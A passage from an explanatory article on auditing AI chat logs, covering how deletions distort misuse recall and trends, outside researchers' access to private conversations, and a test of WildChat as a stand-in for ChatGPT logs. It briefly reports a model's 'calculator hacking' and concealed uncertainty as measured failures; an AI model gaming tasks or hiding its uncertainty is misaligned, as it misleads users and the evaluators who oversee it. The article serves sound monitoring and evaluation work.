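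Deletion can also distort measured recall within the log if the company waits too long to take its sample. If it keeps the 600 confirmed scams as evidence, but users delete 300 of the 400 missed ones before it samples the remainder, recall would appear to be 600/700 (86%) instead of 600/1,000 (60%). To avoid this, the company can draw a random sample from the whole log on the day the search begins and have it labelled before users' deletion requests take effect. When the search ends, the company removes any records the search returned from the sample, which leaves a random sample of the remainder.

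Deleted chats can also distort trends. If half the scammers started deleting their chats before each search, the number of confirmed scams might fall from 600 to 300 with no change in the amount of fraud. Along with each case count, the company should report what share of conversations it could search.

### Access for outside researchers

Outsiders usually can't check a company's figures. Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, acknowledge that AI companies usually can't share private conversations, so often only a model's developer has the best evidence of how it behaves. The developer also chooses what counts as a failure, which records to search and which results to publish, and it has commercial reasons to prefer low numbers. Even preparing for an independent check can expose honest mistakes, such as the gap in Anthropic's first incident scan.

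Users, however, didn't agree to let outsiders read their conversations. In its lawsuit, the New York Times demanded 20 million ChatGPT conversations, partly to find people who had used the chatbot to get around the newspaper's paywall. OpenAI objected in *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) that the conversations were private. A Times spokesperson replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because the court had ordered OpenAI to provide anonymised samples under a protective order.

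If cases are as rare as the scams in the example, 20 million random conversations would contain about 200 of them, and the rest would be of no use to the investigation. Handing over that much text seems hard to justify when outside researchers could have the company run their queries, or examine a smaller sample on the company's computers. For a real check, the researchers should draw the random sample themselves and see which records the company left out.

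Using public conversations avoids the need to read private logs. WildChat's users received free access to a chatbot and agreed to the release of their de-identified conversations. Sheahan and Carroll tested whether WildChat could replace private logs by using failure rates in replayed WildChat conversations to predict those in real ChatGPT use. For three recent models, the predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average. The errors were 1.86 times as large as those of OpenAI's predictions from its own recent logs.

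That is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old, but the range is wide. For 95% of predictions, the real rate was within a factor of about 11. If the estimate from WildChat is one failure in 100,000 conversations, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 9,000 to one in 1.1 million.

The test did reproduce one failure specific to a single model, GPT-5.1's calculator hacking, which appeared on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so Sheahan and Carroll also hid it from the judge. The average error across all the problems rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, though predictions of concealed uncertainty got about three times worse.

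They also ranked models from several companies by how often the judge found any problem in their replies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented conversations, and the two rankings almost matched. However, both rankings may mostly reflect common faults, such as made-up facts, in which case we can learn little about rare faults from their agreement. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it may have been biased towards OpenAI's models.

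WildChat is much less useful for checking a misuse search. Researchers can generate new replies to its old conversations to measure how often a model fails on those requests, but not how many people use the model for fraud today. The people who agreed to publish their chats also probably include few scammers. Only OpenAI could compare the predictions with its private logs, so researchers who use WildChat to assess another company's model can't tell whether their errors are as small.
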